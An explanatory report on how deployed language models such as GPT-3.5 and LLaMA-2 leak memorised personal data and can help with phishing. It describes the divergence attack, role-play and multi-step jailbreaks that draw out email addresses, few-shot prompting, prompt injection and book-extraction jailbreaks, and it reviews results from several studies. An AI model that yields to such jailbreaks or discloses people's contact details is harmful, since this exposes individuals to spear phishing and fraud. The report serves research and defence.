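# Privacy leakage and phishing misuse in deployed language models such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2

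## What GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 are, and what counts as a leak or as phishing help

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, mostly from the web, and then usually train them further to answer questions and hold a conversation. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is the best-known product of this kind.

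Such chat models raise two security problems. They can disclose personal data, meaning information that identifies a person or relates to an identifiable one, such as a name with an email address. They can also help someone write phishing messages, which try to trick the recipient into clicking a link, revealing a password or sending money. Researchers mostly study the two problems separately. In *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy*, Yao, Duan and colleagues (2023) sorted 281 papers and placed the extraction of training data under weaknesses of the models (144 papers) and phishing under attacks that people carry out with them (54 papers). In practice the two problems are connected, because personal facts make a deceptive message convincing.

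Much of the early evidence on both comes from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and from LLaMA-2, a model from Meta, the company that owns Facebook.

### How a developer makes a chat model

These models are first trained on web text. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta trained LLaMA-2 on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from publicly available sources. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that its predictions come closer to the real text. This stage produces a base model, which can only continue text.

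Personal data enters the training data because web pages contain many names and contact details. Meta left out its own users' data and dropped certain sites known to hold a lot of personal information about private individuals. It did no further filtering, partly because heavy filtering can accidentally erase some demographic groups from the data. Dropping whole sites removes the obvious directories, but an address at the bottom of an ordinary web page would presumably remain.

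A base model makes a poor assistant. Predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their remedy, which they tried on OpenAI's earlier GPT-3, has three steps:

1. Hired labellers write good answers to sample prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this.
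2. Labellers rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings.
3. The chat model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model's weights towards higher scores.

For LLaMA-2, Meta collected 27,540 written examples and more than 1.4 million comparisons between pairs of answers. Its reward model learns from each pair by minimising

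$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y<sub>c</sub>* the answer the labeller chose, *y<sub>r</sub>* the one the labeller rejected, *r* the score, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the chosen answer's score pulls ahead. The method has a large effect: OpenAI's labellers preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion.

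Refusal training uses the same methods with different examples. Meta's annotators wrote prompts they expected to elicit harmful answers, then wrote safe answers to them, and later picked the safer of two model outputs. Meta also trained a separate reward model on safety and used its score instead of the helpfulness score whenever a prompt carried a risk label or the safety score fell below 0.15. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers that scored below this threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers.

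Touvron and colleagues illustrate the result with a request for a scam email asking for $10,000. A version from before this safety stage wrote the email, while the final version declined and explained why. This single hand-picked example gives no failure rate, but it shows that refusal training adds a learned response on top of an ability the model already had. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around that response.

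Developers look for jailbreaks through red-team studies, in which people act as attackers to find a system's failures. More than 350 people took part in Meta's. They found that asking early versions for a story or poem, or wrapping a harmful request in positive language, often worked where a direct request failed. Meta used the results in further training. For the smallest model, the number of successful attack prompts per tester fell from 1.8 an hour to 0.45. That is real progress, though a persistent attacker could still succeed. Meta also trained a version with 34 billion weights but held it back because it lacked time to red-team it.

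In the last step, deployment, a company that builds a product on a chat model (the operator) usually places a system prompt before the user's first message. The system prompt is a set of instructions, normally hidden from the user, that defines the assistant's role and limits. Early versions of LLaMA-2's chat model stopped following such instructions after a few turns, and Meta had to train the model specifically to follow them for twenty or more. Several attacks on deployed models exploit the fact that the system prompt reaches the model as text, like the rest of the conversation, and has priority only because of training.

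### The two models, then and now

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com editors, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025). It ran on a tuned version of a GPT-3.5 series model that OpenAI had finished training early that year. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed on 1 March 2023, according to endoflife.date, a community-run tracker of software lifetimes. Developers could use it through OpenAI's API, which lets other software send prompts to the model. By August 2023 it powered the free version of ChatGPT (Ars Technica, *You can now train ChatGPT on your own documents via API*, 2023).

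GPT-3.5 is a family of models. OpenAI released several dated versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a leak or refusal measured on one version may not appear in the next. All of them were closed, so customers could send and receive text but could not access the weights.

Meta took the other course. In July 2023 it published the weights of LLaMA-2 for anyone to download, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion, each as a base model and as a chat model. It had allowed only non-commercial use of the first LLaMA. The new licence permitted commercial use, a change that *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) attributes to a wish to encourage collaboration and new applications. A wave of smaller chatbots followed, built by people who fine-tuned open models like these, according to *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024). (To fine-tune is to train a finished model further on a small set of chosen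 examples.)

Researchers had practical reasons to pick these two models. ChatGPT had more than 180 million users by Yao and colleagues' count, so a flaw in it could affect many people. Researchers could inspect LLaMA-2's internals, repeat an experiment exactly and change one thing at a time. The two models were also close enough in ability that researchers could compare an open model with a closed one without a large gap in skill affecting the comparison. Touvron and colleagues report 68.9% for the largest LLaMA-2 and 70.0% for GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The two scored almost equally on school mathematics, though LLaMA-2 was well behind at writing code.

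The two models received uneven attention, however. *LLM-PBE* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2024) lists nine earlier studies of privacy attacks on language models. Five tested GPT-3.5 or its successor GPT-4, and only one tested LLaMA-2. Some tested only older models.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for two older GPT-3.5 versions, and 23 October for the main Turbo model and all customers' fine-tuned versions of it. The tracker also lists GPT-3.5 Turbo as ended on 23 October, but it covers only OpenAI's own API, so other cloud companies may still run the model. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. By 13 February 2026, OpenAI had retired even the newer GPT-4o from ChatGPT, a model released fourteen months after GPT-3.5 Turbo.

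In July 2026, Meta still offered the LLaMA-2 weights on its official download page to anyone who gave contact details and accepted its *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*. Copies were also available elsewhere, and would remain so if Meta took down its page. One of them, TheBloke's *Llama 2 7B Chat GPTQ*, is a compressed version of the small chat model from an independent uploader and was online in August 2026.

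Researchers can still check a 2023 result on LLaMA-2 by downloading the same weights and running the test again. They can no longer do this for GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's ordinary service, so most of the published results on it cannot be rechecked.

### What an attacker can do to each model

The simplest attacker only sends prompts. This took a free account for ChatGPT, and for LLaMA-2 it takes a computer able to run the model. The company running a closed service can watch for abuse and shut accounts, but nobody monitors a copy on a private machine.

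Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and can weaken the effects of refusal training. OpenAI began offering it for GPT-3.5 Turbo on 22 August 2023, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI now lets users fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for specific tasks* (2023). Customers uploaded their own examples, and the training ran on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI is now closing the service. It stopped accepting organisations new to self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

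Someone who holds the weights needs no such permission. LLaMA-2's licence expressly allows modification, and they can fine-tune the model on anything, edit the weights directly or leave out the system prompt. They can avoid refusal training even more easily by starting from the base model, which Meta published alongside the chat model and which never had that training. Meta's use policy forbids fraud, spam, impersonation and the unauthorised collection of sensitive personal information, but Meta relies on people to report violations, and the terms are unlikely to deter a scammer.

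An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page or email that an assistant may read for its user, and the model may follow them. This is called prompt injection. It works on both open and closed models, and the attacker needs no access to the model, only a way to put text where the model will read it. The target also differs, since the attacker usually wants the user's data.

### Where personal data comes from, and when an output is a leak

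Personal data can reach a chat model's answers from six places.

| Where the data sits | How it gets there | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The developer collects web pages with names and contact details | Anyone who appears online |
| Fine-tuning data | A company trains the model further on its own emails or records | Its staff and customers |
| System prompt | The operator writes names or account details into the hidden instructions | The operator's staff and clients |
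| Conversation | The user types or pastes it in | The user, and anyone the user writes about |
| Stored memory | The service saves facts from earlier conversations | The same people, for longer |
| Live web search | The service fetches pages while it prepares an answer | Anyone with a public trace |

Training and fine-tuning change a model's weights, which contain no separate entry for each person that someone could look up and delete. Researchers call it memorisation when a model has stored a passage that some prompt can make it reproduce, and extraction when someone obtains the passage by querying the model. The system prompt, the conversation, saved memories and search results reach the model as text when it is used. An operator can remove this text, but until then the model has it in full and can copy it exactly. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Privacy*, argue that research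 has concentrated on training data and neglected the risks of deployed systems, where users confide personal details to get better advice.

Customers' data can also become training data for other models. OpenAI trained its early instruction-following models largely on prompts that customers had typed into a test interface, and Ouyang and colleagues filtered personal data out of the training prompts to keep the models from learning customers' details. For the paid fine-tuning of GPT-3.5, OpenAI promised not to use customers' data to train other models.

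A verified leak is an output that someone has checked against a real record and found to match. The check is necessary because a model trained on thousands of company email addresses can construct a plausible address from a name and an employer, even if nobody uses that address. Many studies use the Enron emails, about 500,000 messages by employees of the failed American energy company, because the collection is public and researchers can compare a model's output with the true address. Li and colleagues also cite evidence that many models, including OpenAI's, were trained on it. But the messages are old, come from a single firm and have been on the web for years, so recovering addresses from them is only weak evidence that a model would leak a private person's address that appeared online once.

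A model can leak an address even if it was already public. People post their details for a particular audience, and an address on a single web page is harder to find and misuse than one a service gives to anyone who asks for the person by name. Giving out the address of a company's press office, however, probably leaks nothing. A verified leak shows what the model can reveal, but the harm depends on whose data it was and how hard it was to find before.

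### What counts as phishing help

Ordinary phishing sends the same message to many people, while spear phishing uses facts about one recipient to tailor the message to that person. A chat model can help with either by writing or translating the message. It can also help with spear phishing by gathering and summarising the facts.

Requests for scam emails are easy to recognize, and refusal training targets them directly, but much of the help useful to a phisher looks innocent. A reminder about an unpaid invoice is ordinary office writing until someone adds a false account number, and security teams write imitation phishing messages to train their own staff. Because the request alone may not reveal its purpose, a stricter rule blocks more honest users. Touvron and colleagues found this trade-off in safety training generally. As they added safety examples, wrongful refusals stayed very rare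 on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more frequent on a set of 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous. Counting refusals of openly criminal requests therefore understates the help that a careful attacker can get.

Leaked personal details can help an attacker write phishing messages. For example, a model might disclose a real work address and the fact that its owner pays the suppliers of a small hospital. With the address alone, an attacker can send the usual warning about a locked account, which most people have learned to delete. Knowing the owner's job lets the attacker choose a believable subject (a supplier's bill) and sender, and the same model can turn these into a polite, fluent message in a minute. Whether recipients then click more often is a question for experiments. An attacker does not always need a leak. Du and colleagues warn that a model can infer personal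 traits from people's public posts, and that attackers can use models to run personalised campaigns on a large scale.

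## Training text that models repeat word for word

Language models memorise only part of their training text, but even one memorised email signature can reveal a real person's contact details. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. The estimates vary widely because they come from different models, datasets and tests.

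### Two definitions of memorisation

The most detailed study of GPT-3.5 exists as a preprint and a later conference paper. The preprint, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), distinguishes two definitions of memorization. Gen(*p*) denotes the text a model generates from a prompt *p*.

- A model has *extractably* memorised a training passage *x* if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt *p* such that Gen(*p*) = *x*.
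- It has *discoverably* memorised *x* if the training data contain *p* directly followed by *x*, and Gen(*p*) = *x*.

A developer who holds the training data can easily test for discoverable memorisation by cutting a training passage in two, entering the first part and checking whether the model supplies the rest. Earlier studies that did this with prompts of about 50 tokens recovered roughly 1% of the training text. An outsider usually lacks the first part, so extractable memorisation is closer to what a real attacker can get.

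The developer's test and an outsider's random prompting find sets of memorized passages that overlap only partly. Researchers compared the two methods on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, using 16,647 training passages. The developer's test found 5,010 of them, while random prompting found 2,417 after generating several hundred billion tokens. The two methods had only 1,799 passages in common, so random prompting recovered a little over a third of what the developer's test found. It also recovered 618 passages that the developer's test missed, probably because that test checks only the model's single most likely continuation.

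More recent work measures extraction as a probability. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave a 13-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA the opening of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The model continued it exactly with a probability of about 0.14, although its most likely continuation was slightly different. Counting versions with a few changed tokens raised the probability to at least 0.36. For another open model, OLMo 2 32B, the same allowance raised the share of extractable sequences in a sample of Wikipedia text from 1.42% to 2.57%. Exact matching therefore undercounts extraction, but this matters less for contact details than for books, because an email address with one wrong letter is useless.

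### Searching nine terabytes for a match

OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's training data, so outsiders cannot search it for the model's output. As a substitute, Nasr and colleagues merged four large public training collections (The Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma) into 9 terabytes of text. They counted output as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row, about 38 words, appeared there exactly. In news articles newer than the collections, they had found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations, and they doubled that length to set a cautious threshold.

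Reading 9 terabytes for every query would take too long, so the team used a suffix array. A suffix is the part of a text that runs from some position to the end. The word "banana" has six: banana, anana, nana, ana, na and a. The computer sorts them alphabetically (a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana) and stores only the position where each one starts: 5, 3, 1, 0, 4, 2, counting from zero.

Any string in a text is the beginning of one of the text's suffixes. To find "nan", the computer goes to the middle of the sorted list of suffixes, checks whether "nan" would come earlier or later, discards the other half and repeats until it reaches "nana". Because each step halves the list, searching a text with 9 trillion positions takes only about 43 comparisons. The harder part is building and storing the index, which took up 45 terabytes. Building it and running all the searches took one large machine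 three weeks.

The resulting count is a lower bound. A 50-token match rarely occurs by chance, so the method adds few false cases, but it misses passages that GPT-3.5 learned from pages outside the 9 terabytes or reproduced with a word changed. To estimate how many cases it missed, the team searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 of them on the web, nearly word for word, while the automatic search had found 70. The true rates are probably about twice the published ones.

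### Why GPT-3.5 looked safe

As a baseline, the team prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and measured how much of the output belonged to a matching 50-token run. The open models each produced a billion tokens, and GPT-3.5's chat version produced 50 million.

| Model | Kind | Output copied from the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama 7B | Base model | 1.438% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Follows instructions but does not converse | About 0.85% |
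| LLaMA-65B (first LLaMA) | Base model | 0.789% |
| OPT-6.7B | Base model | 0.094% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Chat model | 0.02% |

The chat model repeated training text word for word at about one-fortieth the rate of the corresponding instruct model. It might have stored very little of that text, or it might have stored just as much but been kept from repeating it by its chat training. A user who sends only ordinary prompts cannot tell which explanation is correct.

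Chat training makes it harder to test for memorised text by asking a model to continue a passage. The service puts the user's input into a conversation format, so the model starts a new answer instead of continuing the user's sentence. The model may also decline. When asked to continue a memorised sentence about the BBC's staff numbers, GPT-3.5 replied that the user had not supplied complete information.

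Chat training also kept LLaMA-2 from repeating memorised text in a smaller test, with 1,000 completions per model. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, the conference version by Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), reports that 4.11% of the output from the largest LLaMA-2 base model was memorised text, while the chat model made from it produced none. An attacker can get around the chat training by using the published base model. No base model was available for GPT-3.5, so its chat training was the only barrier.

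### The divergence attack

On 11 July 2023, researchers discovered that asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to repeat a single word endlessly made it stop behaving like a chat model. It repeated the word several hundred times, then produced unrelated text, a behavior they called divergence. Most of this text was nonsense, but a small fraction was copied word for word from the training data. Only words that form a single token worked, and the most effective yielded over 164 times as much training text as the least effective. The researchers told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack no longer works because OpenAI has patched it.

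Nobody has fully explained why repeating a single token makes GPT-3.5 output memorised training text. During training, developers join many documents into one long sequence with a marker between them, and the model learns to ignore everything before the marker. Nasr and colleagues suspect that a long run of one token has a similar effect, so that the model starts again as a base model would at the beginning of a new document. They found some support in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, whose internal state during the repetition grew close to its state at the start of a text. However, that model stopped repeating the token without producing training data, so the idea explains why the repetition ends but not why GPT-3.5 then output so much memorised text.

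Nasr and colleagues extracted 27,171 distinct passages with about $200 worth of queries. Their preprint had reported more than 10,000 for the same amount. The longest passage, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long. Others included poems, program code, abstracts of research papers, a bitcoin address and a person's email signature.

The team then gave the chat model all but the last 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 longest passages the attack had extracted from it. The chat model supplied the exact ending in only 3.5% of cases, while the instruct model did so in 75%. Both models had evidently memorised the passages during their original training, but chat training had made them harder to elicit, which explains the 0.02%. A developer who ran the standard completion test on the chat model would have missed more than 90% of these passages, even though the model had memorised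 them.

The two versions count personal data differently. For the conference paper, the team used pattern-matching software to find strings formatted like phone numbers or email addresses, which appeared in 1,455 of 15,309 divergent outputs (9.5%). The team warns that such software is not fully reliable. The preprint covered more kinds of data, including postal addresses, social media handles and birthdays, and the team checked suspected items against the 9-terabyte corpus. Of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained personal data that matched the corpus. Among outputs that appeared to contain personal data, 85.8% really did.

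The preprint's figure is higher partly because it covers more categories. It is also the better evidence of leaks because the items are verified. Still, a match shows only that a detail appeared somewhere on the web, and that detail may have been out of date.

Other models were much less vulnerable to this attack. All 12 open models tested diverged, but they rarely produced training text afterwards; LLaMA-65B did so in fewer than 0.14% of cases. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a newer production model, diverged in 44% of 3,750 outputs. Memorised text made up 0.35% of the tokens in the divergent outputs and came from 23 distinct documents. The queries cost $113, or about $5 per document.

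### Estimating what GPT-3.5 still held

The team stopped at $200 because of its budget, while new passages were still appearing. Estimating the total number of memorised passages with the method ecologists use to count fish in a lake would give far too low a figure. Ecologists catch and mark *N* fish, later catch *K* more, count the *L* that carry a mark, and estimate the total as *NK/L*. This assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, but some memorised passages are much easier to extract than others. A common software licence may come out again and again, while an obscure signature almost never does.

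Good–Turing estimation does not need that assumption. It relies on the number of items seen exactly once. More than 93% of the passages extracted from GPT-3.5 had appeared once and 4% twice. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a researcher has 100 distinct passages, of which 93 appeared once and 7 appeared twice. That makes 93 + 2 × 7 = 107 sightings in all, and

$$P(\text{next passage is new}) \approx \frac{\text{passages seen once}}{\text{all sightings}} = \frac{93}{107} \approx 0.87$$

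The next memorised passage has roughly an 87% chance of being one that the researcher has never seen. This estimate comes from the 107 sightings so far, of which 93 were of passages seen only once and 14 were of passages seen repeatedly. Each of those 93 sightings would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 106, and 93 is about 87% of 107.

This is the chance for the next *memorised* passage, and many outputs contain none. It also falls as the collection grows. To project beyond the next passage, the team simulated further collection by repeatedly drawing a passage according to the estimated probabilities and updating the counts. For GPT-3.5, the simulation gave at least 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences.

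Nasr and colleagues regard the estimate of 1.5 million memorised sequences in GPT-3.5 as far too low. When they tested the method on GPT-J, the estimate settled only after they had extracted 500 million examples, more than a thousand times as many as they had from GPT-3.5. If GPT-3.5 followed GPT-J's curve, it would have memorised hundreds of millions of sequences, about a gigabyte of text. This larger figure assumes that two quite different models behave alike, so 1.5 million is the safer number to quote. Neither figure shows how many people are exposed, because much memorised text is boilerplate, and multiplying the number of sequences by the share of outputs with personal data would not give a reliable count.

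### Real addresses and invented ones

In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) measured how many of the email addresses a model writes are real. They used models trained on The Pile, which contains the Enron emails, and checked the generated addresses against a list of 86,689 they had compiled from those emails.

The simplest prompt was a blank email header, with the From, To and Subject lines left empty. Prompted this way 5,000 times, GPT-J wrote an average of 4,963 distinct strings that looked like email addresses over three runs, and 374 of them (7.5%) were real addresses from the Enron emails. The smaller GPT-Neo-1.3B was prompted with sentences that lead up to an address, such as a request to write to someone for support. It produced 1,632 address-like strings, of which only 27 were real Enron addresses, so counting by format alone would have overstated the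 verified leaks sixtyfold. An earlier study with the same model and prompts had reported 245 addresses without checking them against the Enron emails.

The blank header is a worrying prompt because it requires so little knowledge of the training data. GPT-J produced 374 verified email addresses when prompted with the blank header, and only slightly more, 413, when prompted with the first twelve words of real training emails. Real text helped more with phone numbers, producing 180 verified numbers compared with 76 for the blank header. The header probably works because it resembles the beginning of the emails in the training data.

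The verified count can miss leaks, because a real address from elsewhere in The Pile would not be on the Enron list, so some of the other 4,589 strings may be real. The count can also include real addresses that the model constructed from a company's usual pattern rather than memorised. Either kind exposes the owner, but a developer who removes an address from the training text would prevent the leak only if the model had memorised it.

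To tell whether a model has memorised text or is just guessing well, researchers must also test it on text it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) did this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. Given the beginnings of Wikipedia passages from its training data, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly in 7.54% of cases, compared with 1.84% for similar passages it had not seen. About 24% of the apparent extractions were therefore just predictable text. An email address is only a few tokens long, so matching one is much weaker evidence of memorisation than matching 50 tokens.

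They turn the comparison into a formal test. The researcher scores a candidate passage by how probable the model makes it, scores *N* similar unseen passages in the same way, and computes

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of unseen passages that score at least as high}}{N + 1}$$

If a candidate passage scores higher than all 99 unseen passages, its p-value is 1/100. The researcher claims memorisation only if the p-value is at or below a threshold chosen in advance, which limits how often an unseen passage would be classed as memorised by chance.

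One published method tests for memorisation by searching for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. Using this method, Cooper and colleagues got the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 to output a famous quotation from a hockey player, but also a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended. Success with this method is therefore not evidence that a model has memorised the sentence.

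The same work defines extractable memorisation more strictly. A passage must pass the comparison and also be nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of queries. In Llama 3.1 70B, a later model from Meta, some book passages meet the threshold for memorisation even though the probability of generating them is as low as 10<sup>−27</sup>. The model has stored something of these passages, but nobody could ever obtain them by sampling.

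### What makes a model memorise more

Models are much more likely to reproduce text that occurs many times in their training data. Makhlouf and colleagues pooled their results across seven models and all their prompts, and grouped the Enron addresses by how often each occurred in the training data. They recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once (0.2%) and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times (26.9%). The rate stayed below 1% up to 13 occurrences and then climbed steeply. An address occurs this often when it is in an email signature that gets copied into every message and quoted reply. Developers therefore try to remove duplicate text before training, a step called deduplication.

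However, text that occurs only once is not entirely safe. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested GPT-Neo-1.3B on 1,000 benchmark passages that each occurred only once in its training data. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, the best methods produced the exact next 50 about half the time. The usual rate is 1%, so the benchmark passages are almost certainly not typical. Still, the result shows that one occurrence can be enough when the attacker already has the preceding text.

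Larger models memorise more. The cleanest evidence comes from the Pythia models, a family trained on the same data in the same order. With blank headers, the model with 160 million weights leaked 6 verified addresses per run, the one with 410 million leaked 88, and the one with 1.4 billion leaked 263. A ninefold increase in size yielded about 40 times as many real addresses. The larger models wrote more address-like strings, and a greater share of them was real.

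Longer training has a similar effect, particularly when a developer repeats the same text. Nasr and colleagues found that extraction rose with the number of passes over the data, and they suspect this is one reason GPT-3.5 leaked so much. A company that serves millions of users saves money by running a smaller model, and it can make up for the smaller size by training for longer. Because good web text is limited, longer training probably means repeating some of it. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI has not disclosed how long it trained GPT-3.5 or on what data.

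### What newer models repeat

Most of these tests use prompts that nobody would type in ordinary work. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) examined what models repeat when nobody is attacking them. They compared the outputs of three open models, including the recent OLMo 3 32B, with the models' complete training data. When the prompts were everyday sentences, at most 0.03% of the outputs were full copies of 50 tokens or more. The share rose to 0.14% to 0.52% when the prompts were the first 50 tokens of training documents.

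When given no prompt or a single common word, the models generally repeated about as much training text as they did under attack, and sometimes more. Most of this text was duplicated licences, code and templates. Someone who asks a normal question is therefore unlikely to receive a stranger's details, at least from models like these.

For commercial chat models, the most striking recent results concern books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a novel, asked the model to continue it exactly, and then kept asking for more. Two models complied at once. The other two first needed a jailbreak that submits many randomly altered versions of the request until one succeeds. The team counted only near-exact stretches of at least 100 words. For the first Harry Potter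 novel, the best runs gave these results:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The settings differed from model to model, so the table does not rank the models by safety. Most of the team's other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Famous novels also exist in many copies online, which makes them far easier to memorise than a private person's address. Still, the models had refusal training and other safeguards, yet two reproduced most of a novel without a jailbreak. When the team tried again in December 2025, after giving the companies 90 days' notice, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The companies have since released newer models, and these percentages may not apply to them.

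Later models also show signs of this behaviour. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, after finding that leading models reproduced the reference solutions exactly or almost exactly, according to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026). The solutions were also public material that many people had copied, so this finding is weak evidence of how often current models would release contact details. Low rates in routine testing offer little reassurance. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) notes that chat models seldom emit training data under the standard procedures, but that jailbreaks and fine-tuning can still bring it out.

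## Recovering a named person's contact details

An attacker targeting a particular person gives the model a name, and perhaps an employer, and tries to get it to supply that person's email address or phone number. This is harder than making the model repeat whatever it has memorised, because the model must connect the contact detail with its owner. It may have memorised a page that contains an email address and still fail to produce the address when given the person's name.

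The public Enron emails are again the usual test set, because they contain thousands of names with known addresses and using them exposes nobody new. Several widely used websites host the emails, so even a closed model like GPT-3.5 was probably trained on them. The drawback is that Enron addresses usually had the form firstname.lastname@enron.com, so a model can often construct one without having memorised it.

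### Getting ChatGPT to guess

In *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023. They asked it for the email addresses of 88 people who appear often in the Enron emails, 100 who appear rarely, and 50 computer science professors whose universities list their details online. They also asked it for 300 phone numbers from the Enron emails and 50 from the university pages.

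The model refused nearly all direct questions. The team then tried a jailbreak that asks the model to play a role free of its usual rules. This worked only some of the time, so they built a longer version. Before asking for the address, they inserted a made-up reply in which the model accepted the role. They then invited the model to guess if it did not know the answer or had ethical doubts about giving it. They ran each question five times and kept the most common answer, since a real attacker has no list of correct addresses to check against.

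| Details sought | Correct after a direct question | Correct after the simple jailbreak | Correct after the multi-step jailbreak and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 frequent Enron addresses | 0 | 26 | 52 |
| 100 infrequent Enron addresses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 faculty addresses | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 300 Enron phone numbers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 faculty phone numbers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full attack recovered 59% of the frequent Enron addresses, but only 4% of the faculty addresses and no complete phone number. Getting past refusal training makes a model answer but cannot supply details it never learned, and many of the added answers were wrong. For the 50 professors, the simple jailbreak produced 10 addresses and the multi-step version produced 48, but only two were correct in each case. For the infrequent Enron names, the model produced 98 addresses, all wrong.

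Frequency probably explains part of the gap between the two Enron groups. A model has many chances to connect a name with an address when the two appear together in hundreds of messages. Makhlouf and colleagues found the same tendency when they counted how often each address occurred in the training data. But the frequent addresses also all used Enron's domain, while the infrequent ones all used other domains. The questions mentioned the organisation or domain, so the model could apply Enron's naming pattern to the frequent names and had much less information for guessing the rest.

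Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that recovering addresses that follow a pattern does not prove memorisation. However, they got the model to reproduce one long Enron email word for word, so its training data evidently included at least part of the collection. The 59% therefore includes both memorised and guessed addresses, in unknown proportions. The faculty figure is a better guide to the risk for someone with an ordinary web page, though it may still be too high because professors tend to appear on more pages than most people.

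### How much the attacker already knows

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DecodingTrust*, a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, removed the easiest guesses by leaving out every address at Enron's own domain. They tested about 3,300 of the remaining pairs of names and addresses from the Enron emails, and varied what the attacker supplied. These are each model's best results across the different prompts:

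| What the prompt contained | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The email text before the address (50 to 200 tokens) | 5.23% | 3.97% |
| The name alone | 0.09% | 0.15% |
| The name and five other people's addresses at different domains | 0.52% | 0.43% |
| The name and the correct domain | 5.01% | 21.28% |
| The name and five other people's addresses at the same domain | 44.47% | 48.19% |

Given only a name, both models recovered almost no addresses. Adding five example addresses from the same domain raised the rate to nearly half. Wang and colleagues suggest that the domain helps a model find the memorised address. However, the examples also show how that organisation forms its addresses, so a model could copy the pattern instead. Even without the right domain, the models got the part before the @ sign right in up to 22% of cases. Someone who has five colleagues' addresses can often work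 out a sixth without a language model, so the highest figures are weak evidence of a leak.

Small changes in wording also mattered. When the prompt gave the domain but no examples, GPT-3.5 produced 0.21% of the addresses if the request was a full sentence, and 5.01% if it looked like a form with the email field left blank. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model against the sentence version. If so, the model had learned to recognise one style of request, and an attacker could get around the training by using another.

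### LLaMA-2 and a test for guessing

These studies are difficult to compare because each team chose its own prompts and scoring. LLM-PBE, a toolkit Li, Hong and colleagues released in 2024, puts datasets, models, attacks and defences into one Python package, so researchers can change one part and keep the others fixed. Its data include the Enron emails, European court cases, program code and a collection of system prompts. It covers extraction, jailbreaks, attempts to reveal a system prompt, and membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular text was in the training data.

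In the extraction test, the toolkit gives a model the words before an address in the original email and checks whether the model completes the address correctly. In the jailbreak test, it counts how often a model answers a request for private information instead of refusing. Invented answers also count as successes, so the score is weak evidence of real leaks.

| LLaMA-2 size | Complete Enron addresses recovered | Success of hand-written jailbreaks | Success of jailbreaks written by another model |
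|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 3.54% | 58.2% | 72.4% |
| 13 billion | 3.72% | 56.7% | 68.0% |
| 70 billion | 4.59% | 47.4% | 58.9% |

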